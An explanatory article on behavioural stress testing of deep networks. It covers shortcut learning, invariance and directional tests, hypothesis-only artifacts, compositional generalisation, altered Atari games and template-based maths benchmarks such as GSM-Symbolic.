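# Behavioural stress tests of deep networks: how they are done and what they show

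## What it means to stress-test one network on its own

In a behavioural stress test, researchers change a trained neural network's inputs in a planned way and compare its outputs with what it should have produced. They do this because a network that handles ordinary examples very well may handle slightly different ones badly, and the usual way of scoring networks does not reveal this.

A deep neural network is a computer program that turns an input (a photograph, a paragraph of text) into an output (a category, an answer) through many layers of arithmetic. The output depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, an algorithm repeatedly runs the network on examples, measures the errors and adjusts the parameters to reduce the errors. Once training ends, the parameters stay fixed. The network, or model, is then a function f that assigns an output f(x) to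 every input x, including inputs unlike anything in the training data.

### What standard test accuracy promises

Engineers usually split their data at random, train the network on one part and test it on the rest. The network's standard test accuracy is the share of these held-out examples that it gets right. Because the split is random, both parts come from the same probability distribution P. The test estimates the network's risk, R_P(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], which is the average penalty ℓ for answering f(X) when the right answer is Y, over examples drawn from P. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, risk is the error rate, and accuracy is one minus risk.

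A good score therefore supports the prediction that the network will make errors on further examples from P about as often as it did on the test. This prediction is justified only for P, because two functions can agree on nearly everything that P is likely to produce and disagree everywhere else. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a network was trained on and the data it is tested on, and standard test accuracy gives no basis for predicting how the network will perform under one.

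*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates the problem with a three-layer network trained to tell images of stars from images of moons. In the training images, a star always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and a moon at the top left or bottom right. The held-out images followed the same pattern, and the network classified them easily. On images where position no longer went with shape, it did no better than random guessing. At least three rules fitted the training images: classify by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. All three rules also give the right answer on the held-out images, so testing on more images of that kind could not have shown which rule the network used.

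The rule based on position is a shortcut, meaning a rule that works on the training data and the standard test but fails when some incidental pattern disappears. Shortcuts differ from overfitting, in which a network fits its training examples so closely that it fails on held-out ones. The standard test therefore detects overfitting, but a network that uses a shortcut scores well on it.

Larger and more natural datasets have the same weakness. Cows in photographs mostly stand on grass, and Geirhos and colleagues cite networks that recognised cows well there but not in other places, such as on a beach. They also describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly poorly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital from signs such as a metal token in the image, and could then guess fairly well from that hospital's overall rate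 of pneumonia.

A network's generalisation is fragile if it performs well on new examples of the familiar kind but collapses under changes irrelevant to the task. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020) give a clear example in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*. They trained a standard image network to decide whether a line drawing contained a closed outline or one with a gap, among scattered distracting line segments. The network was right on 99.95% of new drawings of the same kind. They then tested it on 15 variants of the drawings without further training. It remained accurate when the outline had more edges than before, or when the outline was curved and not too large. Accuracy fell nearly to chance on variants that changed the width or colour of the lines, which have no bearing on whether an outline closes. The drop remained when the team reset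 the cut-off between "open" and "closed" to its best value for each variant, so a badly placed cut-off could not explain it by itself.

Such a network can generalise, and this one coped with several kinds of drawing that were new to it. Geirhos and colleagues describe the general pattern as "a failure to generalise in the intended direction", and point out that image networks also generalise too far, labelling abstract patterns as guitars with high certainty. A tester therefore has to say what the intended direction is before calling a result a failure.

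### Required behaviours and three types of test

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, make that statement part of the definition. A required behaviour, which they call a contract, is an explicit statement of what the network should do, worded so that a test can show it to be false. A stress test checks a required behaviour by observing the network's outputs on inputs designed for the purpose. For example, "The network gives the same answer when the background changes" can be tested, since one changed answer counts against it, but "The network understands animals" is too vague. The standard test also checks a required behaviour, but only the one about average performance on P.

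D'Amour and colleagues distinguish three types of stress test, and one hypothetical network can illustrate all three. Suppose it sorts photographs of farm animals by species and gets 95% of 1,000 held-out photographs right.

A stratified evaluation compares subgroups of the test set. The tester picks a feature A, such as the time of day, and scores the examples with each value of A separately. Suppose 900 of the photographs were taken in full daylight and 100 at dusk, and the network gets 873 of the first group right and 77 of the second. Its accuracy is 97% by day and 77% at dusk. If it was required to be equally accurate at both times, it fails, but the failure is hard to see in the overall accuracy of 95% because few of the photographs were taken at dusk. This type of test needs no new images, only a record of when each one was taken.

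A shifted evaluation scores the network on a distribution P′ that differs from P in a chosen way. One method keeps each correct answer y and replaces the input x with a transformed version T(x). For the farm network, the tester might add artificial fog to all 1,000 photographs. Another method uses a different source of data, such as new photographs from mountain farms in winter. The tester might require accuracy to stay within two percentage points of the original 95%.

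In a contrastive evaluation, the tester makes matched versions of each input and compares the network's answers to them. Suppose the tester takes 1,000 photographs of animals in meadows and pastes each animal onto a beach. The network's answer goes from right to wrong on 45 photographs and from wrong to right on 25. Accuracy falls only from 95% to 93%, because the gains offset most of the losses. Yet the network has changed its answer on at least 70 animals because of the scenery, and each change breaks the rule that scenery must not matter. The tester does not need to know the right answers to make this comparison, only that both versions should get the same one. But a network that answered "cow" to everything would also pass, so a contrastive result means little without an accuracy figure beside it.

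D'Amour and colleagues used such tests mainly to compare retrained copies of the same network, which matched on standard accuracy but performed differently under stress. Any of the three types of test can also be run on a single network.

### The yardstick

Testing a network on its own means judging it without reference to how people perform on the same inputs. The farm examples illustrate the possible standards. Measuring accuracy in fog requires an answer key. Testing with the beach photographs requires a stated rule that two answers should agree. The limit of two percentage points is relative to the network's baseline, which is its own performance under ordinary conditions.

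Researchers test the largest current models in the same way. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave six models multiple-choice medical questions with and without the accompanying images. On questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 80.89% with images and 67.56% without. Because many of these questions might have been answerable from the text, the team picked out 175 that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. GPT-5 got 66.28% of these right with the image and 37.71% without it, while random guessing would yield 20%. Something other than the image was helping the model answer correctly, perhaps the frequency of certain diagnoses or a memory of published questions. This conclusion rests on an answer key and the model's two scores, and doesn't depend on how well a physician would do without the image.

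Stress tests can also measure consistency. A language model may answer the same question differently each time, and each sampled answer is called a rollout. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 elementary questions, arranged in families of four close variants. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was correct on 97.8% of single rollouts. It scored 92.4% when a family counted as solved only if all sixteen rollouts, four on each question, were correct.

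A different line of research tests people and networks on the same stimuli. According to *Can you hear me now?* (2020), such studies are used either to establish when a machine has reached "human-level" performance or to find out which aspects of human perception it shares. In one of the largest, *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues recorded 85,120 responses from 90 people to 17 sets of sketched, filtered, noisy or otherwise altered images, and showed the same images to 52 networks. The best networks matched or beat human accuracy on most of the sets, though people saw each image for only a fifth of a second. However, the networks tended to make mistakes on different images than people did. A stress test of a single network can establish how far accuracy falls at a given level of noise, or that a rule holds for one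 change and breaks for another, but without human data it cannot establish whether the network sees as people do, or whether it is better or worse than they are.

Human results can also show whether a hard test is solvable. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), three people averaged 96.1% on 85 visual problems, so defective pictures cannot explain why GPT-5.5, the best of six models tested, solved only 10.6%.

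Comparisons of this kind are difficult because the two sides must face equivalent conditions. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, observes that a person and a network looking at the same photograph do not receive the same input, because human vision is sharp at the centre of gaze and blurred around it, whereas a network may get the whole image at uniform resolution. The choice of stimuli matters just as much. An earlier study had shrunk photographs to the smallest crop that people could still recognise. One further reduction cut human recognition by 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1, but cut recognition by computer vision algorithms by only 0.14, which the researchers took as a sign that the algorithms lacked something essential to human vision. Funke and colleagues repeated the procedure with crops selected by a network's own responses, and the network's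 recognition fell by 0.99. Much of the apparent difference had come from testing the algorithms on crops selected by human responses.

Leaving people out of the comparison does not remove human judgement from the test. People write the answer key, and they make mistakes. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) describes expert audits of six physics benchmarks, all of which turned out to have flaws in their materials or grading. The flaws made leading models look substantially weaker than they were. People also choose the questions. Kelly and colleagues kept a family only if at least three of four human raters had solved its original question, so human performance determined what counted as elementary even though it played no part in the models' scores. The same raters turned out to be a poor guide to what models find easy. Across 19 categories of question, human and model accuracy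 had a correlation of −0.64. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, and found counting objects in pictures easy, where the models were weak. (The researchers had selected questions that made at least one model fail, so the figure may not hold for questions in general.)

Deciding which changes should not matter requires the most judgement. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution to a task is "in the eye of the beholder", even where people have firm expectations about it. A shift in hue is irrelevant to whether a photograph shows a cow, but it is decisive for a network that grades tomatoes by ripeness. The network trained on stars and moons counts as failing only because the researchers wanted it to detect shapes, since nothing in the images made shape the correct rule and position the wrong one.

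### Evidence from inputs and outputs

A behavioural stress test uses only a network's inputs and outputs as evidence. Sometimes nothing else is available, because a company keeps its model's parameters secret. Even when the parameters are available, they may not help much. In *Artificial cognition*, Taylor and Taylor (2020) note that some image networks have too many parameters for a person to read through in fifty years. They compare studying such networks to the work of psychologists, who since the 1860s have inferred hidden mental processes from people's responses to carefully chosen stimuli.

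The inference depends on changing one thing while holding the rest fixed. Taylor and Taylor give the example of PilotNet, a network from the chip company NVIDIA that takes images of the road ahead and outputs a steering angle. Activity inside the network led its developers to suspect that it steered by contours on the ground. To check, they shifted only the parts of the image they thought important, then only the remaining parts, then the whole image. Shifting the supposedly important parts changed the steering angle about as much as shifting the whole image, while shifting the rest hardly changed it. The test itself used only images and steering angles. It identified what PilotNet responded to, but not how the network computed its response.

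## Stating the required behaviour and choosing what to change

PilotNet's developers could test their suspicion because they could name the parts of the image that should affect the steering and the parts that should not. Most questions about networks, such as "Does it understand negation?", are too vague to test until someone says which outputs would count as a no. Taylor and Taylor see a gap in research on explaining networks because researchers seldom state a hypothesis and then try to prove it false.

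### One vague question, worked through

To test how a sentiment classifier, a model that labels text as positive, negative or neutral, handles negation, the tester first decides how negation should affect the label. Negating a positive verb turns praise into complaint, so one required behaviour is "A sentence that negates a positive verb gets the label 'negative'." The model fails this requirement if it gives even one such sentence a different label.

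The test sentences should be simple enough that a failure has few explanations besides the one being tested. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, which builds such sentences from templates. Its template for negated positive statements is "I [negation] [positive verb] the [thing]". Two negations ("didn't", "can't say I"), two verbs ("love", "like") and three things ("food", "flight", "service") give 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 sentences, and longer lists give hundreds. Google's commercial sentiment model had a failure rate (the share of sentences it labelled wrongly) of 76.4%. The vocabulary could also have caused these failures, so the test needs a control without negation. On short sentences with plainly positive or negative words, such as "I like this seat", the same model's failure rate was only 15.0%, so most of the failures came from the negation.

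Ribeiro and colleagues tested three other required behaviours, all involving negation. A sentence that denies something bad ("The food is not poor") should be labelled positive or neutral. So should one in which the denial comes at the end ("I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't"). Denied praise should be labelled negative, even when neutral words separate the denial from the praise ("I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great"). They ran the tests on commercial models from Microsoft, Google and Amazon, and on BERT and RoBERTa, two research networks trained first on large amounts of general text and then on sentences from film reviews. Every model's failure rate depended on the kind of negation. RoBERTa failed 2.6% of cases in the first test, 7.2% in the second and 30.2% in the third. The commercial models failed between 18.8% and 54.2% of cases in the first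 test and at least 90% in the other two.

Scoring the held-out sentences with negation separately would have missed most of these failures. About 18% of the held-out film-review sentences contained negation, and BERT classified 91.5% of those correctly, but it failed on 84.8% of the template sentences with a negation at the end. Real reviews that contain "not" usually contain other words that show whether they are positive or negative, and the templates leave those words out.

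Testers mainly use five kinds of change, and each comes with its own required behaviour.

| What the tester changes | What the network should do | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| A detail irrelevant to the task, such as a name or a typing error | Give the same answer | The answer depends on that detail |
| Something relevant, with a known effect on the answer | Move its answer in the predicted direction | The network ignores the change, or follows a rule that gives one answer to both versions |
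| Information the task needs, which the tester removes | Fall to the level of guessing | If it still succeeds, other clues are giving the answer away |
| The way familiar parts combine | Do as well as on familiar combinations | It learned particular combinations and no general rule |
| The layout, colours or opponents in a game | Keep scoring | Its play depends on an incidental feature of the training game |

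### Changes that should leave the answer alone

CheckList has three types of test. A minimum functionality test is a set of simple examples with known answers, like the negation sentences above. An invariance test changes the input in a way that should not affect the output, and a directional expectation test changes it in a way that should move the output in a particular direction. The last two don't need known answers, so Ribeiro and colleagues could run them on real, unlabelled tweets to airlines.

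Almost any edit slightly shifts the probability a classifier outputs, so they had to decide how much change to tolerate. In the invariance tests, they counted a failure only if the label changed and the probability moved by more than 0.1. Even so, replacing one place name with another (such as "Cuba" with "Canada") made Google's model fail in 20.8% of cases, and adding a random link or user name made Amazon's fail in 24.8%. In one directional test, they added an insult such as "You are lame" to each tweet. Google's sentiment score became more positive by more than 0.1 for 34.6% of the tweets, compared with 0.8% for Microsoft's.

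The same edit can serve in both invariance and directional tests. Ribeiro and colleagues also tested BERT on deciding whether two questions from the website Quora are duplicates. When they changed a person's name in both questions, BERT's answer should have stayed the same, but it changed in 11.8% of cases. When they changed the name in only one, the questions no longer matched, but BERT still classified them as duplicates in 35.1% of cases. A network that ignored names would pass the invariance test and fail the directional one, so it is worth running both. GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems, applies a similar idea by changing both names and numbers.

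CheckList's figures describe models from 2019, and failures on simple items have since become much rarer. In a recent counterpart, the elementary exam by Kelly and colleagues, the best model failed only occasionally, even when it had to answer every variant of a question correctly every time.

### Changes that should move the answer

A directional test is most informative when the tester suspects a particular shortcut and can find cases where the shortcut and the proper rule give different answers. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) built such a test for natural language inference in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*. In this task, a network reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral).

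They suspected that networks assumed a premise entails any sentence made up of its own words. This rule works for the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge". It fails when the premise becomes "The actor was paid by the judge", because the words are the same but the payment goes the other way. A standard test would barely reveal the mistake. MNLI, the collection of sentence pairs on which they trained the networks, has 392,702 training examples. Only 261 contradict the word-overlap rule, while 2,158 support it.

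The team's test set, HANS, contains 30,000 pairs from 30 templates, and the rule gives the right answer for half of the pairs. The set also covers two narrower versions of the rule. Under the first, a premise entails any unbroken run of its words, so "The doctor near the actor danced" would entail "The actor danced". Under the second, a premise entails any complete clause inside it, so "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would entail "The artist slept". To rule out other explanations, the team excluded implausible sentences such as "The book read the student" and used only verbs that appeared at least 50 times in MNLI in the relevant constructions.

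All four networks tested scored well on MNLI, and BERT got about 84% right. On HANS, they were almost always right where the rule worked, but their scores were mostly below 10% where it failed. Guessing would have given 50%, so networks that were nearly always wrong must have been following something systematic, and the suspected rule predicts exactly these errors.

BERT did not always follow the rule. It got 39% right on one kind of overlap ("The actor and the doctor saw the artist" does not entail "The actor saw the doctor"), but 0% when the subject and object changed places. McCoy and colleagues retrained the networks with 30,000 extra examples built on the same templates, and most of them did very well on HANS. Because the networks could have memorised the templates, the team repeated the retraining with some templates held back. BERT handled some of the missing templates but did worse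 than before on others. After training on many passive sentences that were not entailments, it got 0% on passives that were. Adding examples had removed the broadest form of the shortcut, but the network could also learn a new one from them.

BERT still does poorly on HANS in recent work. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025) retrained it ten times, with average accuracy of 84% on MNLI and 52% on HANS. The networks answered "entailment" to 94.7% of the HANS pairs, so they were right on about 97% of the half where that is the correct answer and about 7% of the other half. *UNMASK* (2026), which presents a method for finding shortcuts in training data, reports 9.5% for BERT on the word-overlap cases where the rule fails. Giving less weight in training to examples a shortcut could solve raised this to 54.3% and lowered MNLI accuracy by about one point, but results varied widely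 between runs.

A larger model does much better. Min and colleagues gave the same pairs to OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model, without special training, and it scored 91% on MNLI and 82% on HANS. When they added a formal diagram of each sentence's meaning to the prompt, the HANS score rose to 87% but the MNLI score fell to 75%. The diagrams exaggerated small differences in wording, and the model became more likely to reject entailment in general. A model can score higher on a test that targets one wrong answer by favouring the opposite answer, so the two halves of HANS need separate scores.

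### Removing information the task needs

If a test hides part of the input and nobody could answer without that part, a good network should do no better than guessing, and a high score is a warning sign.

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. Without the premise the task makes no sense, because there is nothing for the hypothesis to follow from. Yet the classifier got 67.0% right on SNLI, an older dataset of the same kind as MNLI, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common SNLI label. On MNLI it got about 53%, compared with 35% for the most common label.

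The clues came from how people wrote the sentences. Crowd workers received a premise and wrote one hypothesis that followed from it, one that might be true and one that was false. They often used "nobody", "no" or "never" in the false ones, added a purpose to the uncertain ones, and replaced specific words with general ones in the true ones. The instructions may have encouraged this, since the sample answers for a premise about two dogs in a field included "animals outdoors" and puppies running "to catch a stick".

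This result shows that the dataset contains a shortcut, but not that any particular network uses it. Gururangan and colleagues therefore split the test pairs into those the premise-blind classifier had got right and those it had got wrong, and scored three leading networks on each group. On SNLI, the best network got 93.4% of the first group right and 72.7% of the second. The gap suggests that the networks used the clues, though some pairs in the second group may be harder for other reasons. But 72.7% is far above chance on pairs where the clues had misled a classifier, so this network must also have used the premise.

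In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) studied a task in which such clues seemed to account for all of BERT's performance. Each item has a claim ("Google is not a harmful monopoly"), a reason ("People can choose not to use Google") and two candidate assumptions. The network must choose the assumption that connects the reason to the claim. Here the correct assumption is "Other search engines don't redirect to Google", and the wrong one is that they all do. BERT's best run scored 77%. When Niven and Kao trained it on the candidate assumptions alone, without the claim or reason, its best run still scored 71%.

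They measured how useful a single word could be as a clue. A word's coverage is the share of items in which it appears in one candidate but not the other. Its productivity is the share of those items in which the candidate containing the word is correct. For "not", coverage was 64% and productivity 61% over the whole dataset. A network that chose the candidate with "not" whenever only one candidate contained it, and guessed otherwise, would score 0.64 × 0.61 + 0.36 × 0.50, or about 57%. On the test items alone, the same calculation gives about 52%. The most obvious clue therefore accounts for little of the 71%, and the network must have combined many weaker ones.

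Niven and Kao conclude that clues account for BERT's whole score, because adding the reason to the candidates raised the score by four points and adding the claim raised it by two, which together make up the missing six. But that sum compares the best runs of separately trained networks, so it can show only that clues would be enough to reach 77%, not that the full network used nothing else. Their second experiment gives stronger evidence. They negated each claim, which makes the other assumption correct, and added these new items to the originals. Every candidate is now right once and wrong once, so any rule that uses only the candidates must score 50%. BERT, trained on the original kind of item, scored 53% at best.

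Newer datasets and models have not made these tests obsolete. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that classifiers could also succeed without the premise when language models had written the hypotheses. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) deleted all the nouns or all the verbs from inference items and calculated how much of each model's advantage over guessing survived:

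R = (accuracy after deletion − chance) / (accuracy before − chance)

On MNLI without nouns, GPT-4o kept 56% of its advantage, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 49% and Mistral Large 3 36%. On ANLI, a dataset whose writers tried to fool models, all three kept only 23% to 26%, which suggests that much of the remaining advantage depends on how people made the dataset. But it is unclear what R should be, because a sentence without nouns may still contain enough to justify an answer. The prediction is much clearer when the whole premise is hidden.

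The study also found that without nouns, GPT-4o gave the same answer to 65% of the MNLI items, up from 38%. Its accuracy dropped by 28.2 points, but by only 20.9 after correcting for this bias. Raw accuracy therefore overstated how much the model depended on the nouns.

### New combinations of familiar parts

Someone who learns an invented verb, "to dax", can at once follow the instruction "dax twice". Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, tested whether networks could do the same. Their dataset, SCAN, has 20,910 commands in a small artificial language, each with one correct sequence of actions. "Jump thrice" becomes JUMP JUMP JUMP, and "jump left" becomes a left turn and then a jump. The tester controls the training data as well as the test, so the important choice is which combinations to leave out of the training data.

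Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time, in 180 configurations. When they tested on a random fifth of the commands, held out from training, the best configuration got 99.8% right. When they instead trained on commands that needed at most 22 actions and tested on those that needed 24 to 48, the best score was 20.8%. Telling the best network on this second test how long each answer should be raised its score to 60.2%, so stopping too early caused only some of its errors.

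Their last test on SCAN was closest to the "dax" example. The networks were trained on "jump" only on its own, along with every command for walking, running and looking. They then had to carry out commands such as "jump twice", and the best score was 1.2%. When the held-out command was "turn left", the best score was 90.3%, because the left-turn action also appears in the answers to commands such as "walk left". The networks had therefore seen it in many sequences, while the jump action had appeared only alone. Adding 8 combined "jump" commands to the training data raised the score to 38.3%, and adding 32 raised it to 88.4%. A network that had learned the general rule for "twice" should not have needed dozens of examples with each verb.

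One network that did well with "turn left" could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but, oddly, not the shorter "jump right and turn left".

Researchers disagree about whether the "jump" test is fair. Lake and Baroni concede that a network which has seen "jump" only on its own may lack evidence that it is the same sort of word as "walk". *Jump to better conclusions* (2018), a direct reply, argues that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalisation. According to *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025), the random split probably tests only a weak form of the ability, while the "jump" split is meant to test a strong one. If so, the 99.8% and 1.2% scores measure different required behaviours.

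Later results depend heavily on how the network learns. *Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on the "jump" split under four training schedules, and all of them scored zero. *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025) describes a system called MIRAGE that scored 99.6% on SCAN after training on randomly generated grammars. At test time it could use a library of SCAN's rule patterns, but an ordinary transformer given the same library improved only slightly on long commands and got worse on some other splits. Lake and Baroni had suggested training networks on many small languages in turn, so that they learn how to learn a new one. *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks* (2026) re-examines networks trained that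 way and, as its title indicates, still finds systematic limits.

All these experiments train a network from scratch. A commercial language model's training data contains "jump" in countless combinations, so nobody can run the original "jump" test on one. A tester would need to invent a word and be confident that the training data did not contain it.

### Changing the environment of a game-playing network

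A network that plays a game takes a long series of actions, each of which affects what it sees next. The tester can change the game itself and check whether the network still scores about as well without further training.

Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017), in *Schema Networks*, used Breakout, a game in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. They trained a network on the standard game with A3C, a leading method of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards), then changed the layout but not the physics. The network averaged 0.60 points per game with the paddle a few pixels higher and 9.55 with an extra wall in the middle. The team's own system, which learns cause-and-effect rules about objects, averaged 41.42 with the higher paddle and 35.22 with the extra wall, close to its 36.33 on the standard game.

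The comparison is weaker than it looks, partly because Kansky and colleagues did not report A3C's score on the standard game, so the size of its fall is unknown. Its scores are averages over the best two of five training attempts and vary widely from game to game (the average of 0.60 has a standard deviation of 20.05). Their own system also received each image already divided into objects. Giving similar information to a second version of A3C raised its score with the higher paddle to 11.10 but did not improve its score with the wall. Training was also short, at 200,000 frames, whereas later Atari studies commonly use 200 million.

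The middle wall may also simply make the game harder. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, avoid this problem by making games easier. Their collection, HackAtari, has more than 224 variations of over 33 Atari games. In one, a chicken must cross a road on which the cars stand still. In another, the opponent in the table-tennis game Pong stops moving while the ball travels towards the network's side. The opponent normally follows the ball, so a network can learn to judge the ball's height from the opponent's paddle, and such a network plays badly when the paddle stops. To check that the changes didn't make the games harder, the team had 128 people play 15 of the games and one variation of each.

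Blüml and colleagues tested several kinds of trained network on 17 games, and every kind scored lower on average on the altered versions. This is much better evidence than the Breakout study because the networks had full-length training and a measured baseline. Some drops were less serious than others. Networks trained with a method called IMPALA still scored above expert humans on average after the changes, so the test showed that these networks depended on details of the original games, but not that they could no longer play.

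### Narrow changes or realistic ones

All these experiments use fairly artificial changes. A tester could instead collect new material, such as another year's customer comments or photographs from another hospital. Among image benchmarks, ImageNet-C adds computed noise to existing photographs, while ObjectNet uses new photographs gathered by a different method.

The main reason to make a narrow change is to identify a cause. D'Amour and colleagues describe a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they already thought were cancerous. If its accuracy fell at a new clinic, the cause might be the missing ink, a different camera or a different mix of patients. Erasing only the ink from the original photographs would isolate its effect. Narrow tests can also cover cases that are rare in natural data. Fewer than one in a thousand of MNLI's training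 examples contradict the word-overlap rule, so even a very large sample of similar data would provide little evidence about whether a network relies on that rule.

Those numbers are also a reason to doubt the value of such tests, since failures on sentences that rare may hardly affect users. A failure rate on templates is not an error rate in use, because the tester decides how many sentences of each kind to include. Google's 76.4% does not mean that its model got three-quarters of customers' negated comments wrong. Some templates also produce strange English, such as "The judge by the actor stopped the banker" in HANS, and a network might fail on that sentence because the wording is odd. New data from a buyer's own customers is a better test of how often a product will go wrong for that buyer.

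Some evidence suggests that narrow tests find faults that matter elsewhere. After training on HANS-like examples, BERT also improved on a separate set of sentences with different vocabulary and a construction HANS lacks, greatly on short sentences and modestly on long ones. Ribeiro and colleagues spent about five hours with the Microsoft team responsible for the sentiment model, which had already been through many rounds of testing and customer complaints. The team proposed about 30 tests, and there was time to implement about 20. The team found many faults it had not known about and planned to fix them.

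A tester can also make one small change to realistic material, as CheckList does when it swaps a place name in a real tweet. The text stays as untidy as ordinary writing, and the two versions differ in only one way. The method suits changes that a program can make safely, such as swapping names, introducing typing errors or adding phrases. Reversing who did what to whom in an arbitrary tweet is much harder to automate without producing nonsense or making the correct answer unclear, which is why McCoy and colleagues wrote their sentences from scratch.

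## Making altered inputs whose right answer is known

A wrong answer to an altered question counts against a network only if the answer key is correct and the change has not unintentionally made the question harder. Both conditions are easy to break. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a study of language models on puzzles, included river-crossing puzzles that had no solution. Kelly and colleagues discarded 115 of 251 families of elementary questions after an audit found ambiguity, wrong answer keys and similar faults.

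Testers mainly make altered inputs in three ways: writing a template for a program to fill in, asking a language model to rewrite the original, or editing it by hand. A program can fill in a template thousands of times and compute the answer to each version, but it may choose values that make the task harder. A language model can vary the wording much more freely, but it often changes the meaning without being asked to. Hand editing suits subtle changes to what a problem requires, but it is slow, and an editor who changes how a problem works usually makes it harder.

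### One template and three altered versions

Arithmetic story problems suit templates because a formula gives the answer. In one problem from GSM8K, a popular collection of more than 8,000 school-level problems, a child has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings, and a new tube of bouncy balls brings the total to 62. The answer, the number of balls in the tube, is 62 − 31 − 8 − 9 = 14.

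To make a template, the tester replaces the four numbers with variables and the answer with the formula total − blocks − animals − rings. The tester then gives each variable a range of permitted values and adds conditions. For example, the total must be larger than the other three numbers combined, so that the number of balls in the tube is positive.

The first altered version has a new name for the child's aunt, 25 blocks, 12 animals, 7 rings and a total of 60. The formula gives 16. The program confirms that the values meet the conditions, but the tester should also check that the sum has not become harder. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, use a simple measure of this:

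γ = Σ log₁₀(n)

The sum runs over every whole number n written in digits in the question, so each extra digit adds about one. The original problem has a γ of 5.14 and the new version has a γ of 5.10, so the new version passes.

The second version keeps the original numbers and adds the sentence "Four of the building blocks are red." The answer should still be 14. The tester cannot use the formula to check that the new sentence is irrelevant, so they give the question to people who have not seen the answer key and accept it if everyone answers 14.

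The third version adds "Last week she lent 5 of the stuffed animals to a neighbour." The formula still gives 14, but a careful reader might assume that the 62 toys don't include the ones at the neighbour's house. That leaves 3 stuffed animals, and the answer becomes 62 − 31 − 3 − 9 = 19. Both readings are reasonable, so the tester must reject or reword this version. Otherwise, the tester would mark a network wrong for answering 19.

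### The GSM-Symbolic study

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each. They worried that GSM8K was so well known that its questions had leaked into training data. If a model had memorised the originals, it should do worse on versions that need the same steps but have different names and numbers.

A program confirmed that the original values met each template's conditions and produced the original answer. People also checked ten random versions from each template. After testing the models, the team re-read any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly.

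They tested 25 models, mostly small ones whose parameters are public, and showed each model eight worked examples before every question. They split the 5,000 questions into 50 tests of 100, each with one version of every problem, and compared each model's 50 scores with its score on the original problems. The 50 scores varied considerably. Google's Gemma2-9B, for example, scored more than 12 points higher on its best test than on its worst. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original problems was near the top of the range of those 50 scores, or above it. Changing only the names affected scores less than changing the numbers.

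A second experiment used the GSM-NoOp dataset, in which each problem has an added clause that sounds relevant but should not affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

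| Model | Original 100 problems (% right) | New names and numbers (% right) | Irrelevant clause added (% right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini (Microsoft) | 85.0 | 80.7 | 18.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini (Microsoft) | 88.0 | 82.1 | 22.4 |
| Gemma2-9B (Google) | 87.0 | 79.1 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini (OpenAI) | 93.0 | 94.5 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 |

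Mirzadeh and colleagues tried to help the models by replacing the eight worked examples with eight solved versions of the same problem, all without the extra clause. Llama 3 8B did no better, though some weaker models improved greatly. The team concluded that the models were matching patterns from their training data and could not genuinely reason. Critics replied that the altered questions themselves caused some of the errors.

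### Were the numbers harder?

*Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (Desi Ivanova and two colleagues, ICLR Blogposts, 2025) points out a flaw in the problem about toys that Mirzadeh and colleagues used to illustrate their method. Their template allowed 5 to 100 each of blocks, animals and rings, a total of 100 to 500, and 85 to 200 bouncy balls, which is the answer. The original problem had a total of 62 and an answer of 14, both outside these ranges, so the template could never produce it. A typical version might have 70 blocks, 45 animals, 60 rings and a total of 300, with a γ of 7.75 instead of 5.14. Mirzadeh and colleagues had checked the original values against the template's conditions, but evidently not against its ranges.

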